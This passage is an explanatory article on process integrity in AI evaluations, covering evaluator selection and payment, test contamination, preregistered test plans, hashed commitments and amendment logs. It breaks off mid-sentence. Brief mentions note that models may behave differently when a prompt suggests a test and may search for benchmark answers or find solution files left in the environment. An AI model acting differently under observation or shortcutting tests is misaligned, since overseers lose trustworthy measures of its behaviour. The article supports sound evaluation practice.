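# Process integrity in AI evaluations: guarding against evaluator influence, test contamination and undisclosed changes

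## What process integrity means and how an evaluation can lose it

An AI test result has process integrity when the evaluator used the method declared in the report, tested the model named in it, used test material the model had not seen before, and was free to report the result, whatever it was. A sound test does not guarantee these conditions, just as a good exam proves little about a candidate who saw the questions beforehand.

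An evaluation is any test of an AI model or system. It can be a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule), a red-teaming exercise (in which testers attack the model to make it fail), a study with human participants, or a mix of these. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, asked for comments on draft guidance. Its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

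### From checkpoint to score

Training a language model means adjusting a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer saves copies of the weights along the way, and each copy is called a checkpoint. The same product name can refer to different checkpoints, because the developer can keep training the model without changing its name.

An evaluator uses software to run and test a checkpoint. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes two layers of this software. The evaluation harness provides the tasks, records every step and grades the output. The agent harness lets the model call tools and act over many turns. People often use "harness" to mean the whole setup, including the prompts, the memory, the scoring code and the limits on time and tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Anthropic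 points out that an agent's score measures the model and the harness working together.

The order of work for automated tests is fairly settled. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, sets it out in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The evaluator first writes down what the test should measure and why, then sets the protocol, which covers the questions, prompt format, settings and scoring. The evaluator then tries out prompts and settings until the model performs at the level the test is meant to capture, using different questions from those behind the final score. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests two to five items for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the reported run. It counts mixing these sets among the most common and most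 consequential mistakes, because an evaluator who tunes on the final questions ends up with a harness fitted to them.

After the model answers, a few lines of code can grade multiple-choice responses. For open-ended responses, the grader is often another language model using a rubric, a written list of what earns each score. The Network wants a sample of that model's grades compared with human ones. The evaluator keeps the logs and records the model version, the company that hosted the model, the exact version of the test code and the settings. The evaluator also writes the report, which is all that most readers will see.

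### Evaluations, audits and the people who run them

An audit involves more than an evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give others assurance about them. An audit of a model rests on one or more evaluations and ends in a formal report, so running a benchmark is not enough to count as an audit. People in the field use these terms much more loosely. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" used interchangeably in some places and distinctly in others.

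Evaluators are usually classed as first party (the company tests its own product), second party (a reviewer under contract to the company) or third party (a reviewer with more independence). Bogen thinks these labels matter less than how much control the company has over which systems are tested, which questions the evaluator may ask and what becomes public, and whether the evaluator hopes for a long relationship with the company or others like it. An outside evaluator can lack independence in all of these respects. Bogen's example is METR, a research organisation that has run evaluations in partnership with leading developers and has itself warned against treating that work as meaningful oversight.

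In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, NTIA judged internal evaluations more mature and robust than independent ones at the time. It noted that a company's staff can access material that outsiders cannot, but still thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough.

### Integrity, validity and chance

A score can mislead for reasons that have nothing to do with anyone's conduct. The simplest is chance. Suppose a model answers 60% of 500 questions correctly. Another 500 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures how large such differences tend to be. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

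SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. In the example that is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), about 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 55.7% to 64.3%.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. On one such test, DROP, Miller found that correcting for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Published rankings rarely account for this uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting a software library for these calculations, re-analysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

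Validity is a separate matter, and concerns whether a test measures what people take it to measure. Anthropic's guide gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out on a computer. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the checking code looks in one particular place, an agent can do the job properly and still fail. The score would be misleading even if the evaluator were completely honest. The Network raises a deeper worry about validity. A model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, so its good behaviour there may not carry over to ordinary use.

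Integrity concerns what people did with the test, the model and the result. Imprecise scores, bad tasks and compromised processes need different remedies. Adding questions reduces the standard error but doesn't fix the other two problems. For example, if a model has memorised the answers to a 5,000-question test, its score will have a small standard error but will still be wrong.

Contamination belongs on both sides of this division. It occurs when a model is exposed to the test questions, the answers or close copies of them, in training or during the test. Bogen reasonably treats it as a threat to validity, since a memorised answer is evidence of little besides memory. But the same questions would have measured the right thing in a model that had not been exposed to them. The problem comes from how people handled the questions, and the safeguards against it are mostly rules for handling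 them, so it makes sense to count contamination as a failure of process as well.

### One pass, three histories

In an invented case, a developer's policy lets a model go on sale only if it refuses at least 95% of 500 requests for help with serious crimes. The report gives 480 refusals, or 96%, so the model passes. The standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so the pass is narrow even if everyone involved behaved perfectly. Below are some ways they may not have done so.

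The evaluator may have softened the scoring. Suppose that, of 500 replies, 450 were plain refusals and another 30 opened with a refusal but then supplied a useful part of the answer. The rubric counted those 30 as failures until a manager at the developer objected that they were refusals in spirit, and mentioned the launch date. The evaluator gave way and counted them as refusals, which raised the refusal rate from 90% to 96%. Only the person who controls the scoring can make this change, whether they work inside or outside the developer, though the pressure may come from someone else. A grader who knows which result the client hopes for can also favor that result on borderline replies without meaning to. Some rubric changes are legitimate. The Network expects evaluators to refine rubrics for open-ended answers after looking at early outputs, and asks them to record what they changed, why,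 and how it affected the results. A reader with that record can at least see how the 30 replies were scored and disagree with the decision.

Suppose instead that the scoring was strict, but 300 of the 500 requests had appeared in the model's training data, each paired with an example refusal. The model refuses all 300, along with 180 of the 200 that are new to it. The total is again 480, or 96%, but the rate that matters once the model is on sale is nearer 90%, because people will word their requests differently. The developer chooses the training data, so it is best placed to cause this deliberately. It can also happen by accident, when a bulk download of web pages includes one that contains the test. The evaluator can cause it too, by publishing the questions or by sending them through an account whose traffic the developer keeps and later trains on. A model can also be exposed to answers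 during the test, usually through the evaluator's oversight. The Network warns of shortcuts that include models searching for benchmark answers online and finding solution files left in the testing environment.

An evaluator may also change the scoring rule partway through. Suppose the plan was to give the model each request three times and count it as refused only if the model refused every time. The early results looked poor, so the evaluator switched to one attempt per request, and the report describes only the new rule. If the model has a 96% chance of refusing each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will refuse three in a row only about 88% of the time, so it can pass under the new rule and fail under the original one. Either rule can be reasonable. Anthropic's guide recommends counting only unbroken success where consistency is essential, and a single attempt can be the right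 measure elsewhere. The evaluation loses integrity because the evaluator chose the rule after seeing which one the model would pass, and didn't tell readers there had been a choice.

The model can change as well as the rule. After the first 200 requests, a developer can put a newer checkpoint behind the same name, either to raise the score or because the engineers who ship updates didn't know a test was under way. The 96% then describes a blend of two models, and possibly neither is the one on sale. A hosting company can also change how the model runs without telling the developer or the evaluator. The Network lists quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory), software bugs and altered settings as ordinary causes. Any of these can degrade a model in ways that are hard to spot in a total score. Developers have less reason to prevent this in a test for dangerous abilities,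 where a weakened model looks safer, than in other tests, where it makes their product look worse.

### Why the pressure exists

Developers want their models to do well because good scores help sell them and poor ones can delay their release. Brundage and colleagues call it a structural conflict of interest when companies pursue capability, speed and market position while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release. They include in this conflict the pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early to meet a launch date. The NTIA quotes a commenter who said that letting developers certify their own software "is a clear conflict of interest".

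Developers also have a reason to want accurate tests. A fault found before release is much cheaper than one that customers find, and Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which the British and American government institutes identified safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. A company can sincerely want accurate results from a test and still want the published report to be more flattering.

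Outside evaluators have a different problem, because they need the developer's help to test an unreleased model or to examine what isn't public about a released one. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers typically grant this access under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An evaluator who embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next model, and evaluators can worry about this even if nobody threatens them. Those without this worry often work only from public products and documents, so they can miss problems that these don't reveal. Few evaluators have both a high degree of independence and extensive access.

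An evaluator's motives don't show whether a particular result is accurate. One with every reason to report a flattering score may still have reported honestly. But a reader who sees only the score can't tell, which is why it makes sense to ask how the evaluator got it.

The term "process integrity" comes from work on audit reporting. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) used it for disclosures about how auditors are selected, how they are paid and what conflicts of interest they have. Contamination and undisclosed changes have separate literatures. The first is mostly by people who build and study benchmarks, and the second draws on preregistration, the practice in other sciences of fixing the method before collecting the data. The wider sense of the term covers all three because someone reading a report needs all of them. A reader deciding whether to rely on that 96% gets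 little reassurance from an evaluator's clean finances if the questions were in the training data, or from fresh questions if the checkpoint that answered them never went on sale.

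## Choosing and paying the evaluator

Outside evaluations usually begin with the developer. It either volunteers a model for testing or hires someone to test it, and it controls the terms in both cases, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The choice of evaluator matters because competent evaluators write different questions, treat borderline answers differently, and vary in how willing they are to annoy a client. A developer that knows the field can often guess which evaluators will go easy on its model.

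### Opinion shopping

Opinion shopping means choosing among evaluators, or replacing one, to get a favourable finding. It works even if every evaluator is honest. Take the invented model from earlier, which had to refuse at least 95% of 500 requests. Suppose its true refusal rate is 94%, so it ought to fail, and each evaluator draws a fresh set of 500 requests. Luck will carry the model to 95% or better in about one evaluation out of five. If the developer hires four evaluators and publishes only the best result, the chance that it has a pass to publish is

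1 − (1 − 0.2)⁴ ≈ 0.59

All four evaluators did their work properly, and the published report's methods are sound. The report misleads only because readers don't know about the other three evaluators. They would have trouble finding out, because the contracts are usually confidential. Brundage and colleagues note that sometimes even the evaluator's name is kept secret, and they recommend standard terms of engagement partly to make it harder to shop for a favorable evaluator.

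The damage grows once evaluators notice who gets hired, because a reputation for leniency can help them win the next contract. This happened with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and as Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that failed to get the top grade from one agency could go to another. The ratings stopped reflecting the risk, and investors who relied on them found out when the housing market fell.

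Brundage and colleagues want to forbid any fee that depends on the evaluation's result, but they don't think this is enough, because an evaluator may still believe that future work depends on pleasing the client.

A developer can have good reasons to replace an evaluator, such as missed deadlines or a lack of expertise in biology. Readers of a single report can't tell whether the developer had such a reason or was shopping for a more favorable evaluator. They could tell more easily if the developer publicly named the evaluator before the work began and explained any later change.

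### What evaluators live on

Most organisations that assess frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, are funded by some mixture of donations and payments from developers. METR relies on donations. Its funders include foundations, individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. An earlier version of this rule, described in a forum post by METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, allowed gifts from employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

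METR accepts free tokens from developers, in amounts it calls significant, and uses them for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives. The tokens are a form of payment in kind, since METR would otherwise have to buy them or do without. The developer can stop supplying them at any time.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it runs, but count credits from a provider as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who had designed the test but didn't control the computing, data, funding and model access it ran on never reached more than partial independence. Because the sample is small and the framework assumes that control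 over resources matters, this finding illustrates the problem better than it measures it.

Some free access is hard to avoid, and charging evaluators for access to unreleased models wouldn't make them less dependent on developers. Free tokens for an evaluator's other research are easier to avoid, because a donor could pay for them. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, lists every donation of $70,000 or more on its *Funders* page, with the month and amount. One entry is a $600,000 compute budget from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in July 2026. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI another $22.7 million in October. A list like this lets readers see when an evaluator relies heavily on one donor. Donors can also have strong views about AI, so a charitable grant isn't necessarily neutral.

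METR makes another easy disclosure by labeling each assessment in *Featured Research*, its list of publications, to show whether the company was involved. For example, the GPT-5 assessment is labeled a partnership, and the one on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) puts more weight on payment. Apollo, which specialises in testing AI models for deception, has a conflict-of-interest policy but argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated. This is reasonable, because developers offer very high salaries, and Barnes wrote that METR's fundraising limits whom it can recruit. An evaluator that turns down all fees may keep its independence but lose staff it needs to find problems in the models it tests.

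When governments fund evaluators from public budgets, the evaluators don't need fees or charity. Brundage and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff, while the American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has much less. No developer can directly threaten such an institute's budget. But the institutes, like other evaluators, depend on developers for early access, and a new government can change their priorities or cut their funding.

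### The Gujarat experiment

Much of the case against letting companies choose their auditors relies on reasoning about motives and on scandals in other industries. The best experimental evidence comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India.

In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who took readings in three seasons of the year. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the price of an audit had fallen below the cost of doing one. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

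Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Their sample was all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 of them to the new system and left the rest in the old one.

In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor it had to use. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In these unannounced visits, called back-checks, they measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose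 readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the bottom quarter got 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59% of them above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Auditors seem to have reported numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

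Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system were 29 percentage points more likely than the back-checkers to report a reading as compliant. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%, but some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, auditors in the new system still put 39% of readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new rules. Since the firm had the same management and presumably the same scruples in both systems, the difference is hard to attribute to the new system attracting more honest firms. This suggests that an evaluator's good reputation isn't a sufficient safeguard, and that a poor record under one arrangement needn't continue under another.

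The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% fall. (J-PAL is a research centre with which all four economists are affiliated.) Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The size of the estimated fall also depends partly on a few plants in the old system that had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped those readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had reasons to think the readings were genuine, but the evidence that reporting became more honest is stronger than the evidence for how much pollution fell.

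### What the experiment can't settle for AI

Duflo and colleagues tested all the changes as one package because the sample was too small to test them separately. They also doubted that the parts would work alone. Auditors could take a higher fee and still misreport if nobody checked their readings. Back-checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would win business. The only hint of one part's separate effect is that reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonus began. The researchers hadn't randomised the bonus's timing, so something else may have contributed.

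Anyone who cites Gujarat to support a central fund for AI evaluation should therefore ask whether the proposal includes back-checks. The experiment also didn't test a levy on the audited companies, because the researchers raised the pool's money for the study. Gujarat has since moved closer to such a levy. J-PAL reports that the state adopted random assignment in 2015, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials any say in who audits whom, and that plants pay a fixed cost for the audit.

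A back-check also needs a result that two careful teams should agree on. If two teams measure the same chimney with the same equipment, a large difference between their numbers is evidence against one of them. A second team can rerun an AI benchmark too, often more cheaply than revisiting a factory. But evaluators of AI models also choose the questions, the tools the model may use and how to score doubtful answers, and competent people can disagree about all of these. Paying evaluators for accuracy would work best for the mechanical parts of the job, but for these choices it might reward them for guessing what the second team would say.

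Random assignment works best with plenty of qualified candidates. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, with more capacity than the new system could use. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluation. Many of these organisations focus on particular areas, such as biological risks or deception, so a draw that ignored expertise could easily pick one unsuited to the evaluation.

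The law also required the plants to submit to an audit, and the results went to a regulator that could cut off their utilities. In the year before the study, it had done so at least once to about a tenth of the plants. Even so, roughly 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year. A developer that is free to decline an evaluation can avoid an unwelcome evaluator. 3ie, a funder of the research, adds that local history helped the reform succeed. Courts had long supervised pollution control in Gujarat, citizens had campaigned about it, and even the industries and auditors agreed that the old system wasn't working.

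Duflo and colleagues suggested that in other sectors, where an auditor may need a long time to learn a client's business, an assignment should last longer than a year. That probably applies to AI developers, whose internal tools and records take an outsider some time to understand. The researchers also warned that the benefits might fade, for example if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

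### Letting developers pay but not choose

Kalkar and colleagues propose nearly the full set of Gujarat measures for what they call independent verification organisations, expert bodies licensed to check AI systems. They argue that developers should pay because developers profit from the risks they create and know more about those risks than anyone else. Legislation would require companies to pay sliding-scale fees into a common fund. A fund administrator, governed separately from both companies and evaluators, would assign the work through a committee whose members serve fixed terms and declare their interests. A company could object to an evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a gap in the evaluator's qualifications.

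Evaluators would bid for work by submitting a plan. The committee would first decide which plans were technically adequate and only then compare prices, which should prevent the price war that left Gujarat's auditors without money for measurements. The fund would pay in stages as the evaluator completed the data collection, the evidence and the final report. It would pay no extra for a favourable result, or for finding more failures, because paying for failures would create a conflict of interest in the opposite direction. Gujarat's bonus avoided this by penalising errors in both directions.

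The proposal also includes a counterpart to back-checks. The fund would keep a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. A separate oversight body would review a random sample of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. An evaluator that failed repeatedly could lose its licence.

Parts of this plan have precedents. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that support the regulator's review of their products. Public companies in the United States also pay for the board that oversees their auditors, but they still hire the auditors themselves, so that arrangement is a precedent only for the funding. Kalkar and colleagues admit that many of the bodies in their plan don't yet exist.

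A voluntary version would be quicker to set up. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading developer contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or between $10 million and $50 million per company on the paper's figures. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay evaluators and move them to a different developer after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding.

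The weak point of pooled funding is that a developer that disliked a report could leave or cut its contribution, and the administrators would know this when they chose the next evaluator. Pooling helps because if six companies pay equally, each controls only a sixth of the money. It helps less if all six want more lenient evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues see a similar problem in Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, so it can't take that money back, but the board still needs Meta to top up the trust.

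Other possible payers include insurers and businesses that use AI in sensitive work. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have their own reasons to want an accurate evaluation. Brundage and colleagues favoured looking into these options and wanted to see progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, but they found too little evidence to recommend any particular payment model.

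### Which ties should disqualify someone

Changing who pays doesn't remove an evaluator's other reasons to prefer one result, such as owning shares in the developer. Someone with most of their savings in a developer's stock could lose far more from a finding that delays a launch than they would earn by reporting it. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company under audit and disclose any indirect interest, such as units in a fund that owns the company's shares. Other members of the team could keep their shares but would have to declare them. Kalkar and colleagues favour a tighter rule from AEF-1, an existing standard for AI evaluators, which would exclude anyone who holds direct equity in the company or has an immediate family member who does.

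Many of the people who know how to test AI models used to work for the companies that make them, and were partly paid in shares. Many of those companies are private, so a former employee may be unable to sell at short notice. A strict rule against evaluators holding shares could keep such a person out of the work for years, even if they were willing to give up the shares.

Financial dependence on one client can threaten an evaluator's independence even if nobody owns stock in that client. In other fields, auditors' independence comes into question once a client provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An evaluator that worked only for frontier developers, each paying the same amount, would need at least seven of them to stay below 15%, which few evaluators could manage. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher limit, though evaluators could also reduce their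 dependence by taking on other kinds of client. Any such limit should count the value of free tokens, because otherwise an evaluator paid no fees by a developer could meet the limit while relying on that developer for most of its computing.

Evaluators can also become dependent on a company by selling it advice. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Brundage and colleagues want a strict separation between auditing and consulting. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. A ban would also keep evaluators from having to judge whether their own advice worked.

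People also move between developers and evaluators. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to go easy on it, and one who recently left a developer may be judging friends' work. Cooling-off periods address this by requiring a gap before someone moves in either direction. Brundage and colleagues support them but would allow exceptions where a long gap would exclude too many experts. A recent employee could then join an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, while someone who had not recently worked for the developer led it. They acknowledge that the leader might be in charge in name only while the subcontractor did all the real work. As a partial remedy, they suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

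The case against strict rules is serious. If every plausible evaluator has shares in a developer, or former colleagues or job prospects there, a complete ban on such ties could leave no qualified evaluators. A team with no ties and little skill might miss a dangerous ability, and its clean declaration of interests would make its report look more reliable than it was. Public institutes can't fill the gap on their own either. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have the necessary expertise, capacity and agility, and Kalkar and colleagues mention the salary caps at government-run bodies.

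These objections justify making exceptions to the rules more than abandoning them. It seems sensible to be strictest with the person who decides the report's conclusions and more lenient with a specialist who runs one test that others can check. Disclosure makes exceptions visible, but a reader who learns that an evaluator owns shares in the developer still can't tell how much to lower the score. Some ties would also never appear on a declaration. Kalkar and colleagues point to friendships and shared schools of thought among evaluators and developers' staff, which can leave both groups overlooking the same risks.

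A developer commissioning an evaluation today could give up some of its control without waiting for a fund or a law. It could list qualified evaluators, have an outsider pick one at random, and agree to pay a fixed fee whatever the findings. It could also publish the names of everyone it engaged, including anyone it dismissed, and pay a second team to repeat a randomly chosen part of the work. Nobody knows how much of Gujarat's improvement these steps would reproduce, since the developer would still decide who went on the list and whether to use the same process next time.

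## Writing the test plan in advance and recording every change

An honest evaluator with no ties to the developer can still produce a misleading score by deciding on the method after seeing results. They might try a second prompt because the first seemed to confuse the model, drop a few garbled answers, and stop once the score looks stable. Each decision is easy to defend, but if the evaluator makes them all while watching the score, the score is likely to drift towards what they expected or hoped for.

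Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recounts a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repeats. Many psychologists now preregister their studies, and preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This may be because preregistration leaves less room for adjustment, though people who preregister may also be more careful in other ways. *Reproducibility* (2025) noted that AI research venues didn't require preregistration, and argued that they should.

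### What the plan has to settle

The equivalent in an AI evaluation is a test plan, written before anyone sees results, that states what the evaluator will test, how they will score it and how they will analyse the scores. For the invented model that has to refuse at least 95% of 500 requests for help with serious crimes, the plan might contain the following.

| What to fix | Entry in the plan | What the evaluator could otherwise choose later |
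|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Exact version identifier and dates of access | Which version to report |
| Items | The 500 requests in a named file | Which requests to leave out |
| Harness | Full text of the prompts, all settings, no tools, token limit | The setup that gave the best score |
| Attempts | One per request | One attempt or the best of several |
| Scoring rule | A refusal gives no useful part of the answer; version and instructions of the grading model | How to treat half-refusals |
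| Exclusions | None; a blank reply counts as a failure to refuse | Which awkward replies to drop |
| Threshold | Pass at 475 refusals or more | What counts as a pass |
| Analysis | Share refused, with a 95% interval | Which average or subgroup to emphasise |
| Stopping rule | Stop after all 500 requests | When to stop |

Some of these entries need more detail than one might expect. Vaccaro asks for the exact wording of every prompt, because small changes in wording or formatting can alter a model's behaviour. For open-weight models, she also asks for the precise checkpoint and any reduction in numerical precision. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) offers a template for studies that use language models to label data. In it, researchers state how they will handle answers that the scoring code can't read. For example, they might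 rerun the prompt once with identical settings and drop the answer if it is still unreadable. They also set a rate of unreadable answers above which they will abandon the model.

The stopping rule is easy to overlook. In the earlier example, the model with a true refusal rate of 94% has about a 20% chance of passing by luck when the evaluator sends all 500 requests. If the evaluator instead checks after 100 requests and stops if the refusal rate is at least 95%, the model has about a 44% chance of passing by luck at that point. A second check after 200 requests raises the total chance to about 51%, and further checks would raise it again.

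The evaluator writes the plan after tuning the harness on separate questions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff choose the agent software and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then start six runs of each task in a larger test set. Vaccaro wants the plan to disclose this history, including how many prompts the researcher tried and on which models. A researcher who tried fifteen prompts before settling on one may have done nothing wrong, but if they chose the prompt that produced the result they wanted, registering it afterwards doesn't undo the selection.

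A shorter template may be enough for simple tests. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes one that Hofman and colleagues proposed in 2023 for predictive models. The template fixes the question, variables, data, metrics and baselines before anyone accesses the test set. The compression study added a hard threshold, and the researchers shelved any idea whose effect fell below three standard deviations.

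### Proving that a secret plan hasn't changed

Publishing a plan early can spoil the test, because the developer would know what to prepare for. The evaluator can use a hash function to keep the plan secret and still prove later that nobody altered it. A hash function is a standard calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that produce the same string.

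The procedure takes a few minutes:

1. Finish the plan and add a long random string at the end of the file, such as 32 characters drawn at random from the digits 0–9 and the letters a–f.
2. Calculate the hash of the whole file.
3. Before the first scored run, publish the hash somewhere that records the date and that the evaluator can't edit afterwards.
4. When the report comes out, publish the file, including the random string. Anyone can then calculate its hash and compare it with the one published earlier.

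The random string stops people from guessing the plan from its hash. An evaluator who uses a standard template may leave only a few things open, such as the benchmark, the threshold and the number of attempts. A developer could then write out every likely combination, hash each version and look for a match. If the plan ends with a random string, the developer would also have to guess that string from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, which is too many to try.

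The evaluator can put the test questions and the scoring code in separate files, each with its own random string, and list the files' hashes in the plan. They can then reveal the plan without revealing questions they want to reuse. Everyone involved has to keep the exact files, because a word processor that changes a document's spacing when opening it will also change the hash.

A matching hash does not prove that the evaluator wrote only one plan. An evaluator could write several plans, publish a hash of each, and later reveal only the one that gave the best result. A public register that listed the hash of every plan under the name of the evaluation would expose this, because readers would see hashes whose plans were never revealed.

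The plan also has to be dated before the results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers evaluate AI, has a preregistration time-stamped before the paper was posted, but this doesn't show that the plan came before the results. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), which reports a machine-learning experiment, offers better evidence. The researchers deposited the protocol and decision rules before generating the random seeds, and Software Heritage, an outside archive of source code, kept copies.

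Even an early registration date doesn't prove that the evaluator hadn't already run the test privately. Researchers register a clinical trial before its data exist, but an evaluator can run the whole test on a released language model, see the result, and file the plan the next day. To avoid this problem, Thomas and colleagues suggest registering the method and then running it on the next suitable model to be released.

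They tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, language models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. Those reviews predate widely available language models, so any finding that a substantial share were AI-written would be false. The researchers ran 11 different setups on 20 models. When a setup produced a false finding on one model, about 74% of the time it did not produce one on the next model released. The figure for the other task was about 73%. They then preregistered the experiment itself. Of seven setups that had produced a false finding on the previous model, six did not produce one on the first new model. The protection is useful but incomplete, since about a quarter of the false findings in the main tests carried over to the next model.

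An evaluator hired to test a particular model can't wait and test its successor instead. But if the model is unreleased, the evaluator can file the plan before the developer gives them access, and the developer's access records will confirm that the plan came first. The evaluator could still have tuned the method on an earlier model from the same company, which is another reason to disclose the history of the pilot tests.

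### Keeping an amendment log

Few evaluations go to plan. METR does roughly 1,000 runs for one model, which in theory take a day, but it often has to restart them because the software breaks or a task needs fixing. Evaluators can record such changes in an amendment log, a dated list of every departure from the plan, the reason for it, and whether anyone had seen results at the time. The log should also give the result under both the old rule and the new one, if both can be calculated.

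A good entry for the refusal test might read:

> 14 May. The plan counted a blank reply as a failure to refuse. After scoring, we found that 11 of the 500 replies were blank because the hosting company's server had timed out. We knew the overall score when we decided to rerun those 11 requests. We reran them once with the same settings, and the model refused all of them. The model fails under the original rule, with 471 refusals (94.2%), but passes under the new one, with 482 (96.4%). The report gives both figures, and the server logs are in the appendix.

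A bad entry for the same event would be:

> May. Minor scoring fix to deal with technical errors.

The bad entry is true, and a reader would have no reason to question it. But it omits that the change turned a fail into a pass, and that the evaluators knew this when they made it. The good entry doesn't prove that the rerun was fair, but it gives readers the information they need to dispute it. They could object, for example, that the evaluators wouldn't have looked for server faults if the model had passed.

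*What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* includes a real entry of this kind. After the evaluation but before reaching a verdict, the researchers corrected a denominator from 1,224 to 2,448. They report that the evaluation code and the sixty result records did not change. They also disclose that their software had evaluated each system as it finished training, although the plan required waiting for all sixty, so they had seen outcomes before making the correction. The plan's protections were strict, but one still failed, and readers know this only because the researchers recorded it.

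### What selective reporting does to the numbers

Without a plan, readers can't tell how many results an evaluator had to choose from, and a modest number is enough to mislead them. Suppose two models are equally good, and an evaluator compares them in ten independent ways. Each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant difference by luck. The chance that at least one does so is

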